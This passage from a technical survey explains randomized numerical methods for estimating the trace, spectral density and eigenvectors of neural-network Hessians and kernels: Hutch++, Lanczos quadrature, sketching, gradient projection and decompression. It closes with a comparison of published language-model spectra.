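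XTrace removes the need to choose how many vectors to use for each part. It uses one of its s vectors as the probe and builds Q from the others, repeats this for every vector, and averages the s results. Because the versions of Q differ so little, this takes only 2s products. Epperly and colleagues compared these methods on a matrix from quantum physics with 4,096 rows. When the eigenvalues decayed slowly, plain Hutchinson did as well as the others, with three correct digits. When they decayed quickly, XTrace beat Hutch++, and XNysTrace, a variant for matrices without negative eigenvalues, did best.

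Memory is the obstacle to using Hutch++ on large models. For the 1% guarantee, it keeps about 200 vectors, which take up 800 gigabytes for a model with a billion weights. Hutchinson's estimator needs only a vector or two at a time.

### The Lanczos algorithm

A few sharp directions and many gentle ones can give the same trace. Telling them apart requires the spectral density, the distribution of the eigenvalues, which random probes can also estimate. If v is a random unit vector and uᵢ is the eigenvector for λᵢ, the squared overlap (v·uᵢ)² is 1/n on average. Placing a weight of (v·uᵢ)² at each λᵢ therefore gives a noisy estimate of the spectral density. The Lanczos algorithm approximates this weighted distribution without computing the eigenvectors.

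It starts from q₁ = v. At step j it multiplies the current vector by A and splits the result into three perpendicular parts:

Aqⱼ = βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁ + αⱼqⱼ + βⱼqⱼ₊₁.

The coefficient αⱼ is the inner product of qⱼ with Aqⱼ. The algorithm subtracts from Aqⱼ its components along qⱼ and qⱼ₋₁. The remainder has length βⱼ, and dividing it by βⱼ gives the next vector, qⱼ₊₁. The algorithm doesn't need to subtract components along any earlier vector qᵢ, with i < j − 1, because they are zero. Since A is symmetric, the inner product of Aqⱼ with qᵢ equals that of qⱼ with Aqᵢ, and Aqᵢ is a combination of q₁ to qᵢ₊₁, which are all perpendicular to qⱼ.

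After k steps, the α's form the diagonal of a k × k matrix T, and the β's fill the positions next to the diagonal. The eigenvalues of T are the Ritz values. Each has a weight, the square of the first entry of the corresponding eigenvector of T, and the weights add up to one. The Ritz values and their weights are the only set of k points and weights that reproduces the averages of λ, λ², λ³ and so on up to λ²ᵏ⁻¹ under the weighted distribution. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (Chen, 2024) proves this using the theory of Gaussian quadrature, a classical method for computing integrals from a few well-chosen points.

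For example, suppose a 4 × 4 matrix has eigenvalues 0, 1, 2 and 9, and v overlaps equally with all four eigenvectors, so that each eigenvalue has weight 0.25. Two Lanczos steps give α₁ = 3, β₁ = 3.54 and α₂ = 6.6. Here α₁ is the mean of the eigenvalues; in general, n·α₁ is Hutchinson's estimate of the trace. The Ritz values are 8.77, with weight 0.27, and 0.83, with weight 0.73. After only two matrix-vector products, the larger Ritz value is within 3% of the isolated eigenvalue, and the smaller one represents the other three, whose mean is 1.

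### From one probe to a spectrum

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature (SLQ) averages such runs:

1. Draw a random unit vector v.
2. Run k Lanczos steps from v and record the α's and β's.
3. Compute the Ritz values and weights from T.
4. Repeat for s probes, divide all the weights by s, and combine the points into one distribution.

The estimate takes s·k products in total, and analysts divide them between probes and steps in very different ways. *WinQ* (2026) used 200 probes of 100 steps each for a language model, while Meterez and colleagues ran a single random probe for 1,200 steps and found that the number of steps was always the bottleneck.

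The kernel polynomial method is the main alternative. It rescales A so that all its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, then applies Chebyshev polynomials Tⱼ of A to the probe. These polynomials stay between −1 and 1 on that interval and follow the rule Tⱼ₊₁(x) = 2xTⱼ(x) − Tⱼ₋₁(x), so each new one takes one more product with A. The averages of Tⱼ(λ) over the eigenvalues λ give the coefficients of a smooth density curve. Cutting the series off creates ripples that can make the curve negative, so the method usually shrinks the higher coefficients to prevent this.

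The method needs a range for the eigenvalues in advance, since Chebyshev polynomials grow exponentially outside the interval and a single eigenvalue out there can ruin the estimate. It also spreads its resolution over the whole range, so if a few eigenvalues are thousands of times larger than the rest, almost the entire spectrum merges into one peak. Lanczos needs no range and places its points according to the spectrum. It computes inner products at every step, which requires communication between GPUs, but for a neural network this adds little time compared with the matrix-vector product. *Randomized matrix-free quadrature for spectrum and spectral sum approximation* (Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru, 2022) recommends running Lanczos even when the analyst wants the smooth curve, because the analyst can choose the range afterwards and compute the Chebyshev coefficients from T.

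Matti, He and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Trace Estimation for Parameter-Dependent Matrices Applied to Spectral Density Approximation*, apply the idea behind Hutch++ to smoothed densities. A smoothed density's value at t is the trace of a function of tI − A, so a more accurate trace estimator gives a more accurate density. They use the same random vectors for every t, so they can reuse most of the products, and they prove that about 1/ε random vectors are enough for an error of ε.

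Using the same dataset for every product is safer than using a fresh batch for each one, which saves time but changes A during the run. *Estimating the Spectral Density of Large Implicit Matrices* (Adams, Pennington and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the Chebyshev case. With independent batches, the estimates remain unbiased, but their variance grows rapidly with the degree because the noise disrupts the cancellation that keeps the polynomials small.

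### A guaranteed interval from one run

Gauss-Radau quadrature gives hard bounds on how many eigenvalues exceed a threshold λ. After k steps, the algorithm adds a row and column to T, setting the new off-diagonal entry to βₖ and choosing the new corner entry so that λ becomes an eigenvalue of the enlarged matrix. This takes no further matrix-vector products. The total weight of the Ritz values above λ is then a lower bound on the total weight of the true eigenvalues above λ, and adding the weight at λ gives an upper bound.

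For the 4 × 4 matrix and a threshold of 5, the enlarged matrix has eigenvalues 0.68, 5 and 9.23, with weights 0.68, 0.11 and 0.22. The weight above 5 is therefore between 0.22 and 0.32. Multiplying by four puts the number of eigenvalues above 5 between 0.87 and 1.29. This number must be whole, so two products are enough to prove that exactly one eigenvalue exceeds 5.

This conclusion assumed that v overlaps equally with every eigenvector. With a random probe, the interval is just as certain, but it applies to a weighted count in which each eigenvalue counts as n(v·uᵢ)² instead of 1. If c eigenvalues lie above the threshold and c is much smaller than n, the weighted count has a standard deviation of about √(2c). That is 45 for c = 1,000, an error of 4.5%, but 1.4 for c = 1, an error of 140%. One probe can therefore locate an isolated eigenvalue accurately but leave it unclear whether one,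 two or three eigenvalues lie there. Averaging over more probes, rather than increasing the depth, reduces this error.

Meterez and colleagues drew error bands of this kind around their spectra. A cruder check uses only the Ritz weights. Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021), in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, proved that the estimated weighted fraction of eigenvalues below any threshold is off by at most the largest Ritz weight. For a language model whose spectrum is concentrated almost entirely in one peak near zero, that weight is close to 1, so the check is useless.

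### What the theorems guarantee

The standard guarantees use the Wasserstein distance between the true and estimated distributions. It is the average distance that the eigenvalues would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In their 2021 analysis, Chen and colleagues proved that two distributions on an interval of width w are less than 12w/d apart if their moments (the averages of λ, λ² and so on) agree up to degree d. Since k Lanczos steps match moments up to degree 2k − 1, the error for a given probe is below

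12w/(2k − 1).

Random variation in the probe's weights adds to this, but that variation shrinks as n grows. The probability that the weighted fraction below a given threshold is off by more than t is at most 2·exp(−s(n + 2)t²). For a model with a billion weights (n = 10⁹), one probe (s = 1) and t = 0.0001, that probability is less than one in ten thousand.

The dependence on k can't be improved in general. The same paper constructs, for any t, a small matrix on which SLQ's error exceeds t times the spectral width if it uses fewer than 1/(8t) products. According to Chen's handbook, the limit applies to moment methods more broadly, because some distributions have identical moments up to degree 1/ε but are still a distance of order ε apart. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes about twice as many steps, although the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about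 100.

For eigenvalues scaled to lie between −1 and 1, Epperly and colleagues show that an expected error of ε takes at most k = 38/ε steps per probe and max{1, 14/(ε²n)} probes, where n is the number of weights. For a billion weights and ε = 0.01, 14/(ε²n) is 0.00014, so one probe with 3,800 steps is enough. The 2021 theorem requires fewer steps. An error of 0.01 is 0.5% of the spectral width, which takes one probe and 2,401 steps at 99% confidence.

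However, an error of 0.01 is much larger than the effects an interpretability researcher would look for. Suppose that 1,000 of the billion eigenvalues are outliers near 1, at the top of the range, and that the rest lie within 0.001 of zero. The outliers make up one millionth of the spectrum, so moving all of them to zero changes the distance by only 10⁻⁶. The bound therefore gives no information about them. An estimate that set every eigenvalue to zero would need no matrix-vector products, and its error would be at most about 0.001, a tenth of the guaranteed error.

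Asking for more accuracy doesn't help, because for ε = 10⁻⁶ the formulas give 38 million steps for each of 14,000 probes. That is about 500 billion products, while a billion would be enough to write down the whole matrix. Counting outliers is also a different goal from getting a small Wasserstein distance, and Epperly and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on a single probe for such goals.

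### Why Lanczos finds the outliers anyway

Lanczos is very good at finding isolated eigenvalues at the ends of the spectrum, for a reason unrelated to the Wasserstein bound. After k steps, the largest Ritz value is the largest curvature along any direction in the span of v, Av, …, Aᵏ⁻¹v. Every vector in this span is a polynomial in A, of degree at most k − 1, applied to v. A polynomial that is small on the bulk of the spectrum and large at an outlier turns v into a vector that points almost entirely along the outlier's eigenvector. Chebyshev polynomials do this best because, among polynomials of the same degree that stay between −1 and 1 on the bulk, none is larger outside it.

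Suppose the bulk lies between −1 and 1 and there is one outlier at 2. For n = 10⁹, the squared overlap of a random probe with the outlier's eigenvector is typically around 10⁻⁹. The polynomial T₁₁ is about 980,000 at 2, so applying it multiplies the squared overlap by nearly 10¹² without enlarging the bulk. The outlier then outweighs the bulk by a factor of almost 1,000. After 12 steps, the top Ritz value is at least 1.997.

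The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, so three more steps are enough for a model with a thousand times as many weights. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) likewise states that a moderate depth is enough for extreme eigenvalues of matrices with up to about 10⁸ rows. The gap between the outlier and the bulk affects the number of steps much more than n does. For an outlier at 1.01, the same calculation gives about 104 steps.

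Finding several outliers takes more steps, roughly one extra for each, because the polynomial must have a zero at every outlier already found before it can concentrate on the next. A run of 100 steps produces only 100 Ritz values, so it can't show 1,000 outliers separately. If the outliers are close together, the run will represent them with a few points of larger weight.

For the rest of the spectrum, Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that k steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/k², where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. With 1,200 steps, this limit is about 1.4 million times smaller than λ₁, which agreed with their Gauss-Radau bands. With 20 steps, it is only about 400 times smaller. The steps resolve the density of eigenvalues at that scale, not individual eigenvalues, because each Ritz value in the tail represents a large group.

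The square comes from the behaviour of Chebyshev polynomials near the ends of their interval. The zeros of Tₖ are about 1/k² apart there, and the polynomial doesn't grow noticeably until about 1/k² beyond the end. The eigenvalues of G lie between 0 and λ₁, so its small eigenvalues are near an end, where the spacing is finer. Zero is in the interior of the Hessian's spectrum. Meterez and colleagues found wider error bands for H and suggest that having to resolve both ends first roughly halves the effective depth. The loss of resolution could be greater for other matrices. If eigenvalues filled the range from −λ₁ to λ₁ evenly, the spacing near zero at 1,200 steps would be about λ₁/400.

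### Rounding errors and ghost eigenvalues

So far we have assumed that the Lanczos vectors are exactly perpendicular, but on a computer they gradually lose this property. Once a Ritz value has converged to an outlier, later vectors should have almost no component along the outlier's eigenvector, but rounding errors introduce a small one. The following steps amplify it, just as they amplified the probe's small overlap with that eigenvector at the start. Eventually a second Ritz value converges to the same eigenvalue.

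The resulting duplicates are known as ghost eigenvalues. In Chen's example, the largest eigenvalues are 1000.00, 588.17 and 345.97, but the computed Ritz values begin with three copies of 1000.00 and two of 588.17. Using these Ritz values to count sharp directions would give five instead of two.

More precise arithmetic only delays the problem, because the stray component grows exponentially. In the example with an outlier at 2, it grows by a factor of about 3.7 per step, so switching from single to double precision would delay the first ghost by only about 15 steps. Meterez and colleagues found that the plain recurrence quickly lost accuracy at a depth of around 100, whatever the precision. Inexact products make the problem worse. Granziol and Juarev analyse how finite-difference errors affect Lanczos, but they assume the errors are independent across steps and average to zero, which is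 doubtful for the truncation error.

Ghosts do less harm to the spectral density than one might expect. Chen summarizes two results from the 1980s and 1990s. Anne Greenbaum showed that the computed T is exactly what Lanczos would produce for a slightly different problem, in which a tight cluster of eigenvalues with nearly the same total weight replaces each original one. Leonid Knizhnerman showed that the error in the Chebyshev moments is about machine precision times a factor that grows polynomially with k. On this basis, Chen and colleagues argue in their 2022 paper that Lanczos tends to outperform explicit Chebyshev methods even without correction.

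This seems to conflict with what Meterez and colleagues found, but they wanted more from the algorithm. An error of 10⁻⁷ relative to λ₁ hardly affects a broad picture of the spectrum but can be significant for eigenvalues a million times smaller than λ₁. Ghosts also use up steps that would otherwise refine the tail. So the uncorrected recurrence is a reasonable choice for a coarse density or the largest eigenvalue, as long as the analyst adds up the weights of duplicates instead of counting them separately.

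The remedy is reorthogonalization, which means subtracting from each new vector any component along the earlier ones. The choice is mostly a matter of memory:

- Without reorthogonalization, the algorithm keeps about three vectors, which take 12 gigabytes for a billion weights in single precision, regardless of depth.
- Full reorthogonalization keeps every vector. For a billion weights, 1,200 steps take 4.8 terabytes, and the 3,800 steps of the worked case take 15.2.
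- Partial reorthogonalization makes the correction only when an estimate of the lost orthogonality becomes too large. This saves time, but the earlier vectors must still be available, so the storage is about the same as for the full version.

Meterez and colleagues used full reorthogonalization. The vectors for one checkpoint of their 150-million-parameter model took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 GPUs. Storing them in 16-bit instead of 32-bit format would have halved this, but it reduced accuracy, and 64-bit storage was no more accurate than 32-bit. At the same depth, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 480 terabytes.

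Keeping the Lanczos vectors also allows approximate eigenvectors to be computed. Multiplying the matrix of Lanczos vectors by an eigenvector of T gives an approximate eigenvector called a Ritz vector, which has one entry for each weight in the network. An analyst who has discarded the Lanczos vectors can still compute a Ritz vector by running the recurrence again and summing the terms as they are produced, but this doubles the number of matrix-vector products.

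## Sketches and random projections for eigenvectors and kernels

A spectral density can show that a model has a few very sharp directions, but relating one of them to a circuit requires the eigenvector, which has one entry for every weight. The Lanczos algorithm approximates eigenvectors from a single random probe, using matrix-vector products that must be computed in sequence. Sketching methods multiply the matrix by many random vectors at once, so the products can run in parallel. Similar random projections compress gradients, which makes the tangent kernel of a large model feasible to compute.

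### The randomized SVD and the Nyström approximation

Let A be a symmetric n × n matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, ordered from largest to smallest in magnitude. The randomized SVD (singular value decomposition, which for a symmetric matrix is an eigendecomposition apart from signs) finds the k leading eigenvectors as follows:

1. Draw an n × s matrix Ω of random numbers, where s = k + p and p is a number of spare columns, often 5 or 10.
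2. Form the sketch Y = AΩ, which takes s matrix-vector products.
3. Orthogonalize the columns of Y to get a matrix Q.
4. Form the s × s matrix QᵀAQ, which takes another s products, and compute its eigenvectors.
5. Multiply the k leading ones by Q to get vectors with n entries.

Multiplying by A stretches each random column most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so the columns of Y lean towards them. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp proved in 2011 that, for Gaussian Ω, the expected squared error of the approximation QQᵀA is at most

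(1 + k/(p − 1)) · (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

The sum contains the discarded eigenvalues, and no rank-k approximation can have a squared error smaller than this sum. Randomness adds only the factor in front, which is 2 for k = 100 and p = 101. An unlucky draw can give an error above this bound, but Epperly and colleagues note that many randomized algorithms can reduce the probability of failure to 10⁻¹⁰ or less with little extra computation.

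For matrices without negative eigenvalues, such as G, F, C and the tangent kernel, the Nyström approximation saves the second round of products. It computes

Â = Y(ΩᵀY)⁺Yᵀ,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, an inverse that leaves out directions in which the matrix is zero. Udell (2026), in *Hunting the Hessian*, puts the cost at s products plus about ns² further operations, with storage for s vectors of length n. The curvature of Â never exceeds that of A in any direction, so its eigenvalues err on the low side. The expected error in the trace has the same form of bound, with the discarded eigenvalues themselves in place of their squares.

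The Hessian's negative eigenvalues can make this method fail. In the two-weight network with y = 0, the eigenvalues of H are 3 and −1. If a probe ω has a quarter of its squared length along the eigenvector for 3 and the rest along the eigenvector for −1, ωᵀHω is zero. The Nyström formula inverts this number, so probes close to ω produce very large errors.

### Heavy tails

Low-rank sketches work well when eigenvalues decay quickly. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, the first 20 leave out only a millionth of the trace. Power-law decay requires a much higher rank. If λⱼ = 1/j for a billion weights, the top 1,000 eigenvalues hold 35% of the trace, the next 1,000 add only 3%, and reaching 90% takes about 120 million.

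A heavy tail of eigenvalues can also make the leading eigenvectors hard to recover. Suppose one eigenvalue is 1 and a billion others are 0.001. A Gaussian random vector has a component of typical size 1 along every eigenvector. Multiplying by A once leaves the component along the leading eigenvector at about 1, but the other components have a combined length of √10⁹ × 0.001, or about 32. A sketch with 100 columns would capture only about 9% of the leading eigenvector's squared length, and one with 1,000 columns about half.

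Multiplying by A a second time shrinks the bulk's contribution to about 0.03, and a typical single column then points within 2 degrees of the outlier's eigenvector. For models with billions of weights, this repeated multiplication, called power iteration, can therefore matter far more than extra columns. Lanczos also multiplies repeatedly, but it keeps the intermediate vectors. Neither method makes a low-rank approximation accurate if most of the trace lies in the tail.

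### Unstable eigenvectors in a stable subspace

Even an accurate product can give an unreliable eigenvector. Suppose that the computed matrix is A + E, where E is a symmetric error that stretches no vector by more than a factor of ‖E‖. The Davis-Kahan theorem says that a subspace spanned by eigenvectors of A rotates by an angle θ with

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/δ,

where δ is the gap between the eigenvalues that belong to the subspace and all the others. (Strictly, the theorem takes the others from the perturbed matrix.) Gaps inside the subspace don't enter the bound.

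For example, let A be diagonal with entries 1.01, 1 and 0, and let E add 0.01 to the entries that couple the first direction to each of the others. Then ‖E‖ is about 0.014. The top two eigenvalues are only 0.01 apart, so the theorem gives no useful bound on the rotation of the leading eigenvector, which turns by about 32 degrees. The second and third eigenvalues are 1 apart, so the theorem limits the rotation of the plane spanned by the top two eigenvectors to about 0.8 degrees. An analyst could reasonably ask how much of this plane lies in a given attention head, but shouldn't interpret the two eigenvectors individually.

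If the eigenvalues follow a power law, there may be no good place to cut off the subspace. For λⱼ = 1/j, the gap after the k-th eigenvalue is about 1/k². Granziol and Juarev's typical finite-difference error of 10⁻⁵ in single precision would exceed that gap from about k = 300 onward. E also includes sampling error from the choice of text, which is probably larger for a language model. Repeating the computation on a second sample and comparing the subspaces would check for this and take little compute.

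### A thousand Hessian eigenvectors

*Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) presents the largest collection of approximate Hessian eigenvectors computed from a sketch. Its algorithm, SEIGH, computes more than 1,000 eigenpairs for networks with over 10 million weights. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues used it to test whether the Hessian's top eigenvectors are concentrated on the network's largest weights, which pruning methods usually keep.

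The overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces with orthonormal bases Q₁ and Q₂ is defined as ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F²/k. It is 1 for identical subspaces, 0 for perpendicular ones, and k/P on average for random subspaces of a P-dimensional space. When one subspace is spanned by the top k eigenvectors and the other by the coordinate axes of the k largest weights, the overlap is the average share of an eigenvector's squared length that falls on those weights. Rotating the top k eigenvectors among themselves doesn't change the overlap, so it avoids part of the instability described above.

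On a network with 7,030 weights, small enough for an exact calculation, the sketched overlap was close to the true one. On a network with over 11 million weights trained on ImageNet, the overlap was always above chance, by a factor of up to 1,000. Chance for k = 1,000 is about 0.00009, so even a thousandfold excess would put only 9% of the eigenvectors' squared length on the largest weights. Fernandez and colleagues also found a stronger effect in larger networks, but the highest possible ratio of overlap to chance is P/k, which grows with the network.

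Storage limits this approach, just as it limits Lanczos with full reorthogonalization. Schioppa (2024), in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape*, had already worked around this limit by compressing the vectors too. He replaced H with the D × D matrix ΦHΦᵀ, where Φ is a random D × P matrix. Multiplying a short vector by this matrix means expanding the vector to full length with Φᵀ, multiplying by H, and compressing the result with Φ.

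A dense Φ would itself be too large to store. Schioppa's AFFD method randomly flips the signs of the vector's entries, then applies a fast Hadamard transform (a relative of the Fourier transform that uses only additions and subtractions). It multiplies each resulting entry by a random number, applies the transform again and keeps D of the results. This takes memory proportional to P and about P log P operations. Schioppa used it to run 1,000 iterations on a GPT-2 model with 770 million weights, where the uncompressed vectors would have taken 3 terabytes.

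Schioppa found that in fine-tuned language models, unlike in smaller networks, the negative eigenvalues did not gradually disappear, and the gradient on classification tasks did not align with the eigenvectors of a few outlier eigenvalues. When he trained models inside random subspaces on a text-generation task, the dimension needed to reach 90% of full performance approached the total number of weights. Earlier work on classification had found much smaller dimensions.

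The compressed matrix estimates small eigenvalues poorly. It preserves the trace of H on average but has only D eigenvalues, so their mean is too large by a factor of P/D, which is 770 for a model with 770 million weights and D = 1 million. Compressed eigenvectors can still show whether a sharp direction persists between checkpoints, since Φ roughly preserves angles. Assigning the direction to an attention head is harder, because expanding it with Φᵀ adds noise about √(P/D), or 28, times as long as the vector itself.

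### Projecting gradients to form a kernel

The tangent kernel consists of inner products of gradients, so replacing every gradient g by a short vector Φg gives an approximate kernel. Applying the same procedure to loss gradients approximates their Gram matrix, the table of all their inner products.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma says how short the vectors can be. For N gradients, about 8 ln N/ε² dimensions are enough to keep every squared distance within a fraction ε of its true value, with high probability. Inner products follow from the identity

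x·y = (‖x + y‖² − ‖x − y‖²)/4.

For vectors of length one, an error of at most ε in each squared length gives an error of at most ε in the inner product. Achieving this for N = 10,000 gradients with ε = 0.1 takes about 7,400 dimensions, however many weights the model has. A million gradients would take only 11,000 dimensions at the same ε, but reducing ε to 0.01 for the original 10,000 gradients would take 740,000.

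In Lin's case with 100 million parameters, projecting to 10,000 dimensions would shrink the Jacobian from 40,000 gigabytes to 4. The projection itself takes time, as *GraSS* (2025) explains. Projecting a gradient to k dimensions takes about kP operations with a dense Φ and about P log P with a fast transform. Factorized projections, which multiply a layer's gradient matrix on both sides by small random matrices, take even fewer operations. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, two 64 × 4,096 matrices reduce the gradient from 17 million numbers to 4,096.

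Accurate inner products don't guarantee accurate eigenvalues. For example, the Gram matrix of 10,000 perpendicular gradients of length one is the identity, so every eigenvalue is 1. After a random projection to 7,400 dimensions, every inner product is probably within 0.1 of its true value. But the projected vectors no longer span 10,000 dimensions, so 2,600 eigenvalues must be exactly zero and the matrix can't be inverted. The largest eigenvalue rises to about 4.7. Projecting to a million dimensions instead would keep the eigenvalues between about 0.81 and 1.21.

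Projection is much more accurate for large eigenvalues. If a feature shared by many examples gave this kernel an additional eigenvalue of 500, projecting to 7,400 dimensions would rotate its eigenvector by only about 3 degrees. Projection is therefore reasonable for finding a kernel's dominant features, but unsafe for claims about its smallest eigenvalues unless the projection dimension is well above the kernel's rank.

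### When attribution scores survive projection

Influence functions estimate how much a training example affected a prediction. They compute scores of the form gᵀ(F + μI)⁻¹g′, where g and g′ are the gradients for the training and test examples, F is the curvature matrix, and μ is a small constant added for stability. The inverse gives the most weight to directions with small eigenvalues, which projection preserves worst. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), a common shortcut is to project the gradients and then estimate F in the projected space.

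*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is safe. Without the added constant, a projection preserves all scores between gradients in the range of F (the space spanned by its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues) only if it maps different vectors in that range to different points. This requires at least as many dimensions as the rank of F, which in a large model is usually about the number of training examples. With fewer dimensions, it is impossible to guarantee a limit on the percentage error in the scores.

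With μ above zero, the rank gives way to the effective dimension

d = Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + μ).

An eigenvalue much larger than μ adds almost 1 to this sum, d, and one much smaller adds almost nothing. The required projection size is proportional to d/ε², and Hu and colleagues also prove that Gaussian projections can't improve on this scaling in the worst case. For 5,000 eigenvalues λⱼ = 1/j, d is about 1,800 at μ = 0.001 and 390 at μ = 0.01. Small eigenvalues stop mattering because μ dominates F + μI in their directions, with or without projection.

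This guarantee bounds the error by ε times the geometric mean of the two gradients' scores with themselves, computed without μ, so a small score between two individually influential examples can still have a large relative error. A new test example can also have a gradient partly outside the range of F. That part doesn't affect the true score, but projection mixes some of it into the estimate, and the bound on this leakage again requires a projection dimension above the rank of F. Factorized projections need a total size that grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

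Hu and colleagues tested the theory on three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each. The errors began to fall once the projection size reached about d, which suggests that leakage is milder in practice than the bound allows. They needed a projection size of 10 to 100 times d to get nearly the best predictions of how retraining on different data would change the model. Raising μ made projection more accurate but did not always make the scores more useful. This matters for interpretability because μ suppresses weak directions, where a rarely used mechanism might lie.

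### Extrapolating from a small submatrix

Decompression methods take a random set of rows and the matching columns from a large matrix, compute the eigenvalues of this submatrix exactly, and extrapolate to the spectrum of the full matrix. For a Hessian, the submatrix contains the second derivatives with respect to a random subset of the weights.

*Spectral Estimation with Free Decompression* (Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on free probability, a theory of large random matrices. The theory describes a matrix's spectrum by a function R(z) = κ₁ + κ₂z + κ₃z² + …, where κ₁ is the mean of the eigenvalues and κ₂ is their variance. If a submatrix has the function R(z) and the full matrix is τ times as large, the full matrix has the function R(τz). The mean therefore stays the same, the variance is multiplied by τ, and the later coefficients grow faster.

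The rule assumes that the matrix's eigenvectors have no special alignment with its rows and columns. The 2025 paper wrongly assumed that random sampling guarantees this. If a diagonal matrix has equal numbers of 0s and 2s on its diagonal, a large random submatrix has nearly the same spectrum as the whole, yet the rule would multiply the variance by τ. *Spectral Estimation with Deformed Decompression* (Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) corrects the mistake and derives a different rule for covariance matrices, which have the form XXᵀ/N.

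Deformed decompression works with XᵀX/N, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XXᵀ/N. Each new row of X adds a term to this matrix, so giving X τ times as many rows multiplies the matrix's R function by τ. Suppose half the true variances in a covariance matrix are 0 and half are 2, and the submatrix has a tenth as many rows as there are samples. The submatrix's eigenvalues then have mean 1 and variance 1.1. For a matrix eight times as large, deformed decompression correctly predicts a variance of 1.8, while free decompression predicts 8.8.

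The tests so far are encouraging but modest in size. The 2025 paper extrapolated the tangent kernel of a trained image classifier from 2,048 rows to 50,000, with an error of 2.9% in total variation (the share of the eigenvalue distribution in the wrong place). But it first removed the near-zero eigenvalues using the full matrix, which an analyst of a larger model wouldn't have. *Free Decompression with Algebraic Spectral Curves* (Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) handles spectra with several separate clusters by fitting a polynomial equation to the submatrix's spectrum. It recovered the Hessian spectrum of an untrained two-layer network with 32,768 rows from a submatrix of 4,096. On a 64,000-row matrix from a diffusion model, its error was 2.2% of the logarithmic range. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature had an error of 5.8% in the same time and 2.7% when run for three times as long. Deformed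 decompression had an error of 3.7% when extrapolating an image covariance matrix from 1,000 rows to 8,000, and it tracked the Hessian of a logistic regression from 1,000 rows to 32,000.

Trained language models are a harder case. Free decompression can't yet handle heavy-tailed spectra, and Mahoney (2025), in *Random matrix theory and modern machine learning*, shows examples of image classifiers whose tangent kernels develop much heavier tails near zero during training. Deformed decompression doesn't cover matrices with negative eigenvalues, which excludes most Hessians. It could apply to G, but its error grows as the loss weights examples less evenly, and cross-entropy gives very different weights to confident and undecided predictions. There is also no general test for which of the two rules suits a given matrix.

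Going from 4,000 weights to a billion is a factor of 250,000, while the largest factor in these tests was 32. At a factor of 250,000, a single outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector is spread evenly over the weights would appear in the submatrix at 1/250,000 of its true size. The methods also return only eigenvalue distributions, so they can't locate a computation in the weights.

### Log-determinants of tangent kernels

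The log-determinant, the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, is used to compare models and depends heavily on the small eigenvalues. Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*, extrapolate it from a subset of the data. Adding an example to the kernel multiplies the determinant by a factor that measures how much of the example's gradient lies outside the span of the earlier examples' gradients. They assume that this factor follows a decreasing power law in the number of examples, fit the law on a few thousand examples and extend it to the full dataset.

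For an image classifier with 50,000 training images and 10 outputs, the kernel has 500,000 rows. A direct calculation took 8.8 days. The extrapolation from 5,000 images took 1.5 hours, and its result differed from the direct one by 0.02%. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature took 1.8 days and was off by 55%.

However, the direct calculation used single precision, which loses small eigenvalues when JJᵀ is formed. If J has rows (1, 0.0001) and (1, 0), the top-left entry of JJᵀ is 1.00000001, which rounds to 1 and makes the matrix singular. In a smaller test with 2,500 images, the log-determinant per image was −4.48 in double precision and 0.43 in single precision. The extrapolation gave −3.50, closer than the single-precision result but still off by about 22%. The 0.02% therefore measures agreement with an imperfect reference, and the true error at full size is unknown.

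## Measured spectra of language models and their main sources of error

Most published spectra of language models are either coarse measurements of very large models or detailed measurements of small ones. They differ mainly in the number of Lanczos steps. The last column of the table uses the rule of thumb that k steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/k² of the largest, which is optimistic for a Hessian.

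| Work | Model | Steps | Reorthogonalization | Text | Finest resolved eigenvalue relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granziol and Juarev | gpt-oss-120b, 120 billion parameters | 10 | none | WikiText-2, 64-token sequences | 1/100 |
| Granziol | DeepSeek's version of Llama, 70 billion | up to 10 | none | samples of WikiText and news | 1/100 |
| *WinQ* | Llama 3, 1 billion | 100 | none listed | 200,000 tokens | 1/10,000 |
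| Meterez and colleagues | their own model, 150 million | 1,200 | full | 10 million tokens | 1/1,440,000 |

### Ten steps on the largest models

For the 70-billion-parameter model, Granziol used a single random probe. On a quarter of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the ten Ritz values ranged from −82,222 to 21,408. One of them, close to zero, had almost all the weight. A Ritz value's weight times the number of parameters is roughly the number of eigenvalues it represents, so the other nine together represent about 50.

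That total is only approximate, and the individual counts are less accurate. The two most negative Ritz values, −82,222 and −81,375, have counts of 1.6 and 0.8. The count for a single eigenvalue varies from probe to probe with a standard deviation of 1.4, so these two Ritz values could be one eigenvalue and its ghost, two eigenvalues, or more. On a sample of news text, the Ritz value of −29,396 has a count of about 0.0000002. A true eigenvalue would get a count that low from about one probe in 3,000, so this Ritz value is almost certainly an artefact.

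The claim that extreme curvature exists is much more certain. Apart from rounding error, a Ritz value can't lie outside the range of the true eigenvalues, so the Hessian on this WikiText sample has at least one eigenvalue of −82,222 or below.

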